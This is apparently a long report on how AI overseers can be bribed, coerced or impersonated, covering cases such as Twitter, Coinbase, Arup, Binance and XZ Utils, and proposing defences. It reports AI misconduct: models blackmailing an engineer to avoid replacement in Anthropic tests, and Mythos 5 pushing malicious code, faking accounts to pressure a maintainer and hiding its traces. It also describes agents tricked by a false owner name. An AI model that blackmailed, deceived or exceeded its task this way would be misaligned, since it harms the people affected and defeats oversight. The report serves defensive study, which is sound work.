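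Back-checks require a measurement that a second team can repeat. Chimney emissions can be measured again, but AI safety has few measurements like that. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Evaluators can't be paid a bonus for accuracy either, because nobody knows the right answer to compare with theirs.

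Some of the work can be repeated, however. A second team could run the same test on the same model, or analyse the same data without seeing the first team's conclusion. Suppose the second team repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the tests and always notices a false result. A single falsified result would go undetected 80 per cent of the time, but six would all go undetected only about 26 per cent of the time. The second team should therefore always repeat any test that could decide the verdict by itself, and check the rest at random.

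There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that they don't. The Gujarat trial is still a reason to fix evaluators' incentives before a case of corruption comes to light.

### When evaluators become the target

Deep access also makes evaluators attractive to spies and thieves, and one evaluator may hold secrets from several rival developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning. A spy might learn more by recruiting the right METR employee than by recruiting someone at a single company.

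*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two attacks on the organisation. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key that worked only for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers searched METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. Both attacks came from outside and have no known connection to METR's findings, so they are evidence that evaluators attract attackers, but not that anyone has tried to buy a favourable report.

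METR also limits what each of its own employees knows. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers add their own controls. OpenAI requires a secure environment on its premises, and Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic now sets security requirements for outside testers.

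These controls protect secrets better than they protect evaluators' judgement. Working on the developer's equipment makes it harder for an evaluator to carry data away, but it could also let the developer see what the evaluator is investigating before the evaluator is ready to ask about it. Limiting a project to a few people gives a spy fewer useful people to recruit, but it also leaves fewer colleagues to question a strange conclusion. An evaluation team can reduce this second risk by giving at least two members full access to the same evidence and having each write down a verdict before they compare notes.

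## Bribery and coercion of staff

There is no well-documented public case of someone bribing or threatening an AI company's staff, raters or evaluators to change how a model behaves. The closest evidence comes from other technology companies, and most of it concerns people who sold data. It is good evidence of how attackers find insiders, what they pay and how long the arrangement lasts, but much weaker evidence of whether a corrupt insider could take control of an AI system. An insider who sells data only has to get it to the buyer, while one who changes a model has to keep the change hidden for as long as the attacker wants to benefit from it.

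### Twitter employees recruited for Saudi Arabia

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to help prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa with problems such as impostor accounts. He could use an internal tool, Profile Viewer, that showed the private email address, phone number and IP address of users he looked up.

Abouammo's recruitment began with ordinary business, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024). In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. Binasaker asked for help getting the prince's account verified, and an employee of the prince's foundation later reported an impostor. Abouammo's job was to handle requests like these. In December the two men met in London, where Binasaker gave him a luxury watch that he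 later tried to sell for $42,000. At the same meeting, Binasaker brought up @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

Twitter's records show that Abouammo repeatedly opened the account's private details until February 2015, when he also looked up a second user. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 came after Abouammo left Twitter in May. Investigators never recovered the pair's encrypted messages, and the trial court found no direct evidence that he had passed anything on, but plenty of circumstantial evidence.

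Abouammo also told the FBI that he had introduced Saudi officials to Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who helped keep the service running. The criminal complaint, quoted in WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, alleges that Alzabarah opened the data of more than 6,000 users in six months of 2015. Twitter questioned him late that year after receiving a warning about him. He left the country the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then went to work for the prince's foundation and has never stood trial.

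The FBI confronted Abouammo in October 2018, more than three years after he had looked up the accounts. He told two agents at his home in Seattle that the money was for consulting, then went upstairs and made a false invoice while they waited. The file's creation time showed that he had made it during their visit. In 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

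The appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentence. Abouammo left prison in June 2025, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction over the invoice in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco for something he did in Seattle. The ruling did not affect his other convictions.

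The recruitment is the part most likely to happen again at an AI company. An employee who looks after government customers would also get invitations and requests for favours. A request to change how a chatbot describes one of the government's critics could easily look like another customer complaint.

### Support agents at Coinbase

Support agents at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to see customers' accounts to answer their questions. Coinbase outsourced some of this work to TaskUs, a Texas firm with a service centre in Indore, India. TaskUs paid its workers in India $500 to $700 a month, according to a source in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025).

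Coinbase (2025) told regulators that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customer data. A person who claimed to be one of the hackers said his team bribed the workers and passed the data to other groups that specialised in deceiving customers. A lawsuit alleges that a named TaskUs employee began stealing records in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). According to ForkLog, the suit also accuses team leaders and operations managers of taking part, and alleges a price of $200 for each photograph of customer data. TaskUs says it identified two employees who had illegally accessed a client's information, and that customers' negligence claims are without merit.

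The stolen data covered more than 69,000 customers and included addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. The agents couldn't reach anyone's money or passwords. The criminals instead used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency.

Over several months, Coinbase's monitoring caught individual workers looking at records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them. But it only concluded that they belonged to a single campaign after the criminals emailed on 11 May 2025 to demand $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and, in its *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million, or about $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. In December 2025 its chief executive announced that police in India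 had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

A company that buys ratings could easily make Coinbase's mistake. If one vendor drops a rater for strange judgements in March and another vendor drops a second rater in April, neither will suspect that the same attacker bribed both raters unless someone at the AI developer compares the two cases. The comparison would also be harder than it was for Coinbase, because a dishonest rater looks at the material they are supposed to see.

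### Threats to Google and Apple staff in Russia

Russian authorities pressured employees who may have had no control over the product. In 2021, supporters of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny had an app that told voters which candidate was best placed to beat the ruling party. Google and Apple offered it in their app stores.

Russia's censor first ordered Google and Apple to block the app on 19 August, and on 16 September it threatened them with massive fines (Meduza, 2021). That day a senior member of parliament also warned publicly that their staff could face criminal charges (Fortune, 2021). Sources told the *New York Times* that the authorities had gone further and named specific Google employees. Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting in a parliamentary election. A person close to Google said it removed the app because officials had threatened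 to imprison its local staff. The evidence that Apple's employees faced the same threat is weaker and also comes from anonymous sources.

The app's removal was public from the start. A Kremlin spokesman welcomed it as "compliance with legal requirements", since Russian courts had banned the content, and Google stayed in the Russian market. Some Google employees were angry and passed around an image with the slogan "Putin the user first", according to BusinessLIVE's *Staff revolt as Google pulls voting app for Russia’s opposition leader* (2021).

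Google's management approved the removal, so this was not strictly an integrity attack, and no password or approval rule would have prevented it. But it is the most relevant of these cases to AI, because the threats changed what a product offered. A government could use the same threats to make a developer stop its chatbot from discussing an opposition candidate. Voters might not notice if the chatbot's answers about that candidate became a little vaguer, whereas they soon notice when an app disappears.

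Criminals have also threatened people who do have the necessary access. In the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast in 2004, a gang took two officials' families hostage. Violence against AI companies has so far had no known connection with their models' behaviour. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026) also mentions threats outside OpenAI's headquarters. Police gave no motive at the time, and the report mentions no demand to change ChatGPT. The attack is evidence of hostility, and that a stranger can easily find out where a senior executive lives.

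### Blackmail by the AI system itself

An AI system might also try to coerce the people who oversee it. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by having Claude Opus 4 act as an office assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it, along with compromising information about the engineer responsible. It attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of these simulations. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) cites this result as a sign that such attempts are likely.

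Anthropic then gave 16 models from several developers a similar scenario, without instructing them to blackmail anyone, and published the results as *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates don't show how likely an AI office assistant is to blackmail its boss, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement and put the damaging secret in front of it. Anthropic also said that it knew of no such case in real use. The artificial setting may have raised or lowered the rates. When Claude Opus 4 stated that it believed the situation was real, it chose blackmail in 55 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was probably in a test.

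Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never resort to blackmail in this test. That is a large improvement, though the scenario is now famous and a model may recognise it. Conversely, Pistillo and colleagues note that bad behaviour in a contrived test doesn't necessarily carry over to real use, but they still think the capability is reason enough to prepare.

Dassanayake and colleagues point out that an AI system could also offer an employee a future reward, or convince them that it deserves more freedom. In 2025 they judged that existing models probably couldn't keep up such a campaign against real people. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so that judgment is out of date.

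### What a bribe has to outweigh

An employee who cared only about money would accept a bribe if:

B > p × L

B is the bribe, p is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the employee would lose if caught, including the job. The table applies this to four kinds of worker. The support agent's pay figure comes from the Coinbase case, and the rater's comes from the union survey of US data workers. The other figures are assumptions, chosen to show how pay and detection interact.

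| Worker | Loss if caught | Chance of getting caught | Bribe that would cover the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced support agent | $3,600 (six months' pay) | 50% | $1,800 |
| Rater | $11,310 (six months' pay) | 10% | About $1,100 |
| Clerk who approves an AI agent's payments | $25,000 (six months' pay) | 80% | $20,000 |
| Engineer who can edit a system prompt | $2 million in future pay and shares | 30% | $600,000 |

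The rater earns three times as much as the support agent but would take a smaller bribe, because nobody is likely to notice a dishonest rating. At the price alleged in the Coinbase lawsuit, the support agent would need to sell nine photographs to make up for the risk of being caught.

Whether such a bribe is worth paying depends on what the attacker gets for it. One rater is cheap to bribe but can usually change very little. Bribing the payments clerk is worthwhile only if more than $20,000 can go out before somebody notices, so a company could make the bribe unprofitable by capping what one person may approve in a week. Bribing the engineer is unlikely to be profitable for most criminals, particularly if the edit lasts less than a day, as the edit to Grok did in May 2025.

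States are less sensitive to price than ordinary criminals. Abouammo received $342,000, counting the watch at the price he asked for it, and the Supreme Court mentions only two dissidents whose information he supplied. An ordinary criminal could not have profited from that. A government that will pay so much to identify two critics might pay at least as much to influence what a popular chatbot tells millions of people about those critics.

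Prison should raise L far above the loss of a job, but only for people who expect to face trial. Alzabarah's escape reduced his expected punishment to almost nothing, and his new job presumably made up for part of the loss of his old one. Abouammo served time, but the court originally ordered him to forfeit $242,000, about $100,000 less than he had received. In the Coinbase case, the arrest in India came at least seven months after the company dismissed the workers it had caught.

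People don't make decisions this coldly. Many would refuse any sum, and a resentful employee might help for nothing. Recruiters can also avoid presenting a clear choice, as Binasaker did by starting with requests that were part of Abouammo's job. The formula is still useful to a defender because it shows that doubling the chance of detection deters an employee from taking a bribe as much as doubling what they have to lose.

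### Why outsourced staff are such common targets

Bribery among outsourced staff is usually attributed to low pay, but a poorly paid worker is useful to an attacker only if they have access to something valuable. Sergio Garcia, who runs a firm that investigates cryptocurrency crime, told Weiss and Roberts that support agents were the weakest point in the chain because they had an economic reason to accept bribes. Agents must be able to open any caller's account, so companies tend to give every agent access to a great many accounts. An attacker can then approach dozens of agents and needs only a few to agree. The criminals in the Coinbase case targeted several outsourcing firms and succeeded at more than one.

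Outsourcing makes the problem worse because the outsourcing firm hires and supervises the workers, while its client owns the data and suffers most of the damage. If team leaders at TaskUs really were involved, an agent who reported the scheme to a supervisor might have been reporting it to a participant.

Twitter employed both Abouammo and Alzabarah directly, so outsourcing doesn't fully explain these cases. Like the Coinbase agents, both men had access to far more private data than any one task required. The known cases are also a biased sample, because stolen customer data tends to come to light when criminals use it or demand a ransom. An engineer paid well to secretly alter a model might never be discovered.

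Raters resemble support agents in their pay and their distance from the company they serve, but they have less access. A typical rater sees one task at a time and can't look up a particular customer, as a support agent can. A vendor's data manager is a closer match to a support agent, because the manager may be able to edit thousands of ratings and probably earns much less than an engineer at the AI company.

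### Which defences would have helped

Narrower access would have helped most at both Twitter and Coinbase. A support system can keep an account closed to staff until its owner asks for help, then open it only to the agent who takes the request. An engineer who keeps servers running rarely needs a user's phone number. A limit of ten accounts a day would also have held Alzabarah to about 1,800 accounts in the period when he opened more than 6,000, though it would not have stopped Abouammo, who needed only two.

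Daily limits on changes do little to protect a system prompt, because an attacker may need to change it only once. An AI company should therefore restrict who can change it and grant permission only for a particular task and a short time. An attacker who can't predict who will have permission next week will struggle to know whom to bribe.

Better pay is affordable but only a partial defence against bribery. TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked on Coinbase's account in January 2025. Paying that many workers an extra $600 a month, which would have roughly doubled their wages, would have cost about $1.6 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Coinbase's lowest estimate of its losses. But at the alleged price per photograph, a worker on the new wage could still have made a month's pay from six photographs. Higher pay is easier to justify as a way to treat workers fairly and reduce turnover than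 as a way to outbid criminals.

Vetting before hiring can catch applicants with false identities or a record of fraud. It would probably have missed Abouammo, who met Binasaker only after joining. Suspicion of foreign employees would not have helped either, because he was American. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US government also keeps checking people after clearing them, monitors activity on classified networks and tries to intervene early with anyone who seems to be heading towards a damaging act. Even these measures have limits. Robert Hanssen, one of their examples, was a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state and hid it for decades.

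Repeated checks on finances and outside interests may be reasonable for the few dozen engineers who can alter a live model. But an employee who expects to lose their job over a debt will hide it, and a blackmailer can then threaten to reveal it. A company that asks about debts should therefore be ready to help employees with them.

Training might well have helped in Abouammo's case if it had taught staff to report gifts and to notice when a contact's requests changed. Verifying a prince's account was a normal task, but the later request for private details about one of the prince's critics should have raised concern, as should the gift of a $42,000 watch. Practising awkward conversations, including one in which an important customer makes the request, would be more useful than annual slides about passwords, which won't prepare anyone for this kind of approach.

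Of these defences, only a confidential way to report approaches or threats directly helps a coerced employee. Abouammo told the FBI that "mounting pressure" from Saudi contacts was one reason he left Twitter. That may have been an excuse, but if it was true, reporting the pressure confidentially and earlier could have protected both him and the users he exposed.

Contract workers need to be able to report to the AI company in their own language, without going through the vendor's managers. The company could also pay for good reports. A $5,000 reward would match the alleged price of 25 photographs, and Coinbase's $20 million fund could have paid for 4,000 such rewards. The company would have to ask for some evidence, such as the messages, or people might invent approaches to claim the money. It should also avoid punishing a whole office for what a few people did. It isn't clear how many of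 the 226 workers laid off in Indore were under suspicion, but workers who expect a report to get everyone laid off have a strong reason to keep quiet.

When a staff member reports a threat, the most useful response is to immediately suspend their power to approve or change anything, on full pay. The attacker then has less to gain from continuing. If the threat is to expose a secret, the company can weaken it by promising in advance that no one will lose their job over a private embarrassment. This promise would work equally well if the blackmailer were an AI model that had learned the secret from office email.

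None of this would have solved Google's problem in Russia, because the state could arrest local employees whatever powers they held. A developer can keep its staff out of countries where it expects such demands, or move them out before it refuses one, but either choice may mean giving up business there. If it gives in, it can at least tell users what it changed and on whose orders.

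## Impersonation of overseers

An attacker who can impersonate the right person doesn't have to bribe or threaten anyone. They can pose as a colleague to staff who control an oversight channel, or use a false name to get a job or earn trust, and so gain a channel of their own. They can also contact the AI system directly and claim to be its owner.

### Posing as someone the staff would trust

In July 2020 hackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to work in the company's IT department. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises what New York's financial regulator found. The callers persuaded employees to type their passwords into a fake login page, then used those passwords on the real one. Twitter required a second step at login, so the real system sent the employees a request to approve the attempt. Some approved it, presumably because they thought it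 was their own login.

Four Twitter employees gave up their credentials to hackers, who took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and several cryptocurrency companies, among others, and posted a scam that brought in just over $118,000 in bitcoin. That is very little for control of accounts with millions of followers, and the regulator worried about what someone might do with the same access before an election. Twitter had no chief information security officer at the time. According to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*, the regulator also blamed the company for not strengthening its security when staff began working from home.

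The case applies well to AI companies, which also have remote staff and powerful internal tools. A caller who obtained the login of an engineer who can edit a system prompt could make an unauthorized change to it, as someone at xAI did in May 2025.

In October 2024, OpenAI reported that hackers it believed to be based in China had emailed its employees while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The emails had malware attached, but OpenAI said its filters stopped them before they reached employees' work inboxes. The hackers didn't need to claim any authority, because employees expect strangers to write to them with problems. OpenAI didn't report any attempt to alter a model, so the incident is evidence that attackers target AI companies' staff, but it doesn't show what these attackers wanted.

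Seeing and hearing a colleague on a video call is no longer good evidence of who they are. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam until the finance chief and several colleagues appeared on a video call. All of them were AI-generated deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. A clerk who approves an AI agent's payments could fall for the same trick, since the job is nearly the same.

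The attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 combined several of these methods. According to Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool in June. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who else worked on the wallets.

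In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the recruiter posed as a project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets, and Binance took nearly four hours to stop them. Binance has frozen or intercepted about 45 per cent of the money. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

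The AI tool is the part of the attack most relevant to other companies. Such tools often have access to many systems to help many employees, and they normally act for whoever is using a logged-in computer. If that was true at Binance, the attackers did not need to trick the tool into treating them as staff, because they were using the engineer's computer. The thieves wanted money, but a tool with permission to edit training data or system prompts would be just as useful to someone who wanted to change a model.

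### Getting in under a false name

North Korea has also placed workers inside foreign companies. According to the U.S. Justice Department, thousands of skilled IT workers apply for remote jobs using stolen or invented identities and send most of their pay to the North Korean government. In one case, Christina Chapman kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme used the identities of 68 Americans, reached more than 300 U.S. companies and brought in about $17 million. A judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

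Most of these workers seem to have wanted the wages, and some did the job competently, but others stole. Prosecutors allege that in early 2024 someone in a related scheme copied restricted technical files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. There is no public case of such a worker altering an AI model. But a person hired as a machine-learning engineer would have authorised access from the first week, and the employer's background check would have covered a different person, who had never heard of the job. Someone working through a rented rater account would also not be the person who was vetted, but would have less access.

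An impostor can sometimes gain control over software without being hired. Much of the software that AI companies depend on is open source, so anyone can read it and propose changes. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, decides which changes to accept. XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include, had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin. From late 2021, a contributor called Jia Tan sent useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts, which nobody has linked to real people, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

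In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have let its owner take over many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few machines in ordinary use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The attacker's patience suggests that a state was responsible, but that is a guess.

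Collin oversaw code and had no role in any AI system, but the same pressure would work on anyone who reviews changes alone and is tired of it. An engineer who approves system prompt edits at the end of a long week is in a similar position, but is paid and knows most of the people who send the changes.

### A model that invented its own contributors

In July 2026 an AI model put similar pressure on a maintainer, although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then created fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier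 activity to look harmless, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A fake identity can therefore remain useful after the run that created it ends.

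Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, and calls the model's treatment of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't remove, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

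In a later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It repeatedly stated, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The plainly invalid arguments that AISI found were all in favour of continuing the attack. In replays of the incident, when asked directly, Mythos 5 often answered that attacking would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it returned to the task.

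Other models also behave this way, though mostly less often. In simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually stated that the results it received were fake. Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in at most 1 per cent of runs. AISI can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

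The people behind Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project and nearly succeeded, while Mythos 5's attempt in AISI's incident took place within four days and failed. But software that can invent contributors this easily could pressure hundreds of maintainers at once, and an attack might succeed if just one tired reviewer gives in.

### Posing as the owner to the AI system

An employee can hang up on an impersonator and check with a colleague, but a language model has only the text it receives. If a message says "I'm the owner of this account, shut the system down", the model receives the same words whether the owner or a stranger typed them. If the rest of the text is also identical, the model is equally likely to obey either person. A more capable model may notice that a story is implausible, but that doesn't help when a false claim has exactly the same wording as a true one.

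Most messages that claim to come from an agent's owner are genuine, but this does little to protect the agent from impostors. If 999 out of every 1,000 are genuine, an agent that believes them all will be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still be fooled by every impostor.

The software that assembles a model's input marks each part as coming from the system prompt, the user, or a document or tool, and a well-built service prevents senders from forging these markers. Developers train the model to rank these sources, with the system prompt above the user, and to treat a command inside a web page or email as information rather than an instruction to follow. Researchers at OpenAI described a version of this in 2024 as an "instruction hierarchy", and other developers use similar rankings.

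Ranking helps most when an attacker can write only in a low-ranking place, such as a web page that the agent will visit. It is much less useful for identifying people. If an owner, four colleagues and an intruder all write to an agent through the same chat service, their messages may all have the same rank. If the intruder has taken over the operator's account, a false instruction can outrank a genuine one from anybody else. The model also follows the ranking only because it was trained to, and a clever message can sometimes get it to do otherwise.

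In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an owner, an email account and control of its own virtual computer, then let twenty researchers interact with the agents for two weeks and try to mislead them. One researcher asked an agent called Ash for private information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris" and tried again. Ash still refused, because the account's permanent ID number was not Chris's.

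Next, the researcher opened a new private chat under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempts and accepted the name without checking the ID number. It complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's standing instructions, which would probably have prevented this. This fix wouldn't help on services without permanent IDs.

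Often the researchers didn't need to pose as the owner. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 did most of what strangers asked, unless the request looked openly harmful. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, Ash gave them a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked to forward the email that contained it.

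Ash gave great weight to instructions from its owner, Chris. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash that it was responsible for a breach of privacy and spent over an hour getting it to agree to leave the server. Chris then told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted Ash to leave, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. This deference is useful if the message really comes from the owner, but an impostor whom the agent accepts as its owner can override everyone else's instructions just as quickly.

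*Agents of Chaos* describes individual cases and doesn't measure how often agents fail. The software was at an early stage, the researchers had given the agents very broad permissions, and the agents did detect some of the attempts. Newer models may well be more suspicious, but even a very suspicious model has little evidence of who is writing when a new chat shows only a familiar name. Agents that take orders from other agents have the same difficulty, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers can pose as trusted agents wherever the connection between agents lacks strong authentication.

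### Which checks would have stopped these attacks

The table gives a judgement, based on the public accounts, of whether each check would have stopped each attack. Signed instructions and verified account identity share a column because both let software check who sent a message before the agent acts on it.

| Case | Hardware security key | Calling back on a known number | Signed instructions or verified identity |
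|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Yes | Yes, by ringing the real IT desk | Only for changes that needed a separate signature |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | No | No | No; email filters stopped them |
| Arup, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, if payments had needed the finance chief's signature |
| Binance, 2026 | Probably not | No | Only if the approver had signed on a separate, clean device |
| North Korean remote workers | No | Sometimes, by reaching the real person or a past employer | No |
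| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | No | No | No |
| Ash and the false "Chris", 2026 | Not by itself | Yes, by asking in the owner's usual chat | Yes |
| Mythos 5's fake accounts, 2026 | No | No | No; a human reviewer stopped it |

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps when logging in. The website sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the site's address, which the browser supplies. If the employee is on a fake page, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. The hackers who phoned Twitter's staff would have captured nothing they could use to log in. Approving a login on a phone doesn't give this protection, because the employee can't reliably tell whose login it is. Two keys each for a thousand employees would cost about $100,000, at roughly $50 per key.

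Keys don't help once malware is on the employee's computer, because the attacker can wait for a genuine login and act afterwards. So they would probably have made little difference at Binance. An attacker can also get around a key by phoning the help desk and posing as an employee who has lost theirs. In 2023 attackers reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by deceiving its help desk in a similar way. A company should therefore replace keys in person, or have a manager who knows the employee confirm the request on a video call that the manager starts.

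Calling back requires even fewer resources. The employee ends the conversation and contacts the supposed colleague using a number from the company's directory, never one from the message. This would very probably have saved Arup $25 million, because the attackers, who faked the finance chief on their own call, would also have had to control the real one's phone. Junior staff find calling back hard because they don't like to doubt a senior executive who has just told them a matter is urgent and secret. It becomes easier if the rule applies to everyone and executives can't waive it.

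Calling a known number only works if there is one. The Binance engineer was dealing with a company that didn't exist, and someone who is secretly looking for another job is unlikely to ask their employer's security team to check the recruiter. Staff need a way to protect themselves without asking. An employer could give engineers a spare computer with no access to company systems and tell them to open any stranger's code on it, without having to explain where it came from.

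False identities in hiring need a different check. Chapman's workers could have used hardware keys, because the employer would have mailed the key to the house where the laptop was. Meeting each new engineer in person before granting access to models or training data would make the scheme much harder. This costs little more than a plane ticket for each of the few dozen people who can change a live system, but it isn't practical for tens of thousands of raters.

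None of the checks in the table would have stopped Jia Tan, who had earned the right to publish new versions and signed them with a valid key. The best defence at XZ Utils would have been help for Collin from people the project had reason to trust, which would have made Jia Tan's offer less welcome. Companies that use such software can also wait before installing new versions. A six-week delay would have avoided this backdoor, though urgent security fixes can't wait that long.

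Signed instructions would have worked well for Ash. The owner's device signs each important instruction, using the same technique as a signed system prompt. The signature should cover the exact wording, the intended agent, an expiry time and a number that works only once. Otherwise an attacker could resend a genuine shutdown order from last month.

Verified identity is less trouble for everyday use. The owner logs in, preferably with a hardware key, and the login service issues a temporary credential that identifies them and lists their permissions. The chat software attaches this credential to every message as separate data that neither the sender nor the model can write. When the agent tries to delete a file, the deletion program checks the credential and blocks the request if its holder isn't allowed to delete that file. This check would have protected the files even if the false "Chris"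 had completely convinced Ash.

The credential should also carry limits. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a system of verifiable identities for AI agents. The threats it lists include an agent that overspends its budget or keeps acting after its permission expires. It also lists owners who deny responsibility for their agents' actions, and a record of signed instructions would make that harder. These protections all depend on the credential issuer. The survey of agent communication points out that an attacker who compromises the issuer can impersonate agents that rely on it.

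This identity check establishes who started a task, but not whose instructions the agent is following. If Chris asks the agent to handle the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest to a stranger, an agent that obeys it does so with Chris's genuine credential. Before an action that would be hard to undo, the program should therefore show the owner exactly what is about to happen, on a screen the agent can't write to, and ask for approval.

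The tools have to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore an instruction even when there is no doubt about it. In one of AISI's replays, the investigators added a section headed "do not attack" to the notes Mythos 5 was working from, and made 16 other changes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

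## Two-person rules and when they fail

A two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to approve a sensitive action, so an attacker who has bribed, threatened or impersonated one of them still needs another. It is meant to stop corrupt insiders, who pass identity checks because they log in under their own names with their own hardware keys. Armed forces and banks have relied on such rules for decades, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. The protection can be very strong, but most of it is lost if the requester can choose the second person or if that person approves without reviewing the request.

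### From missile silos to server rooms

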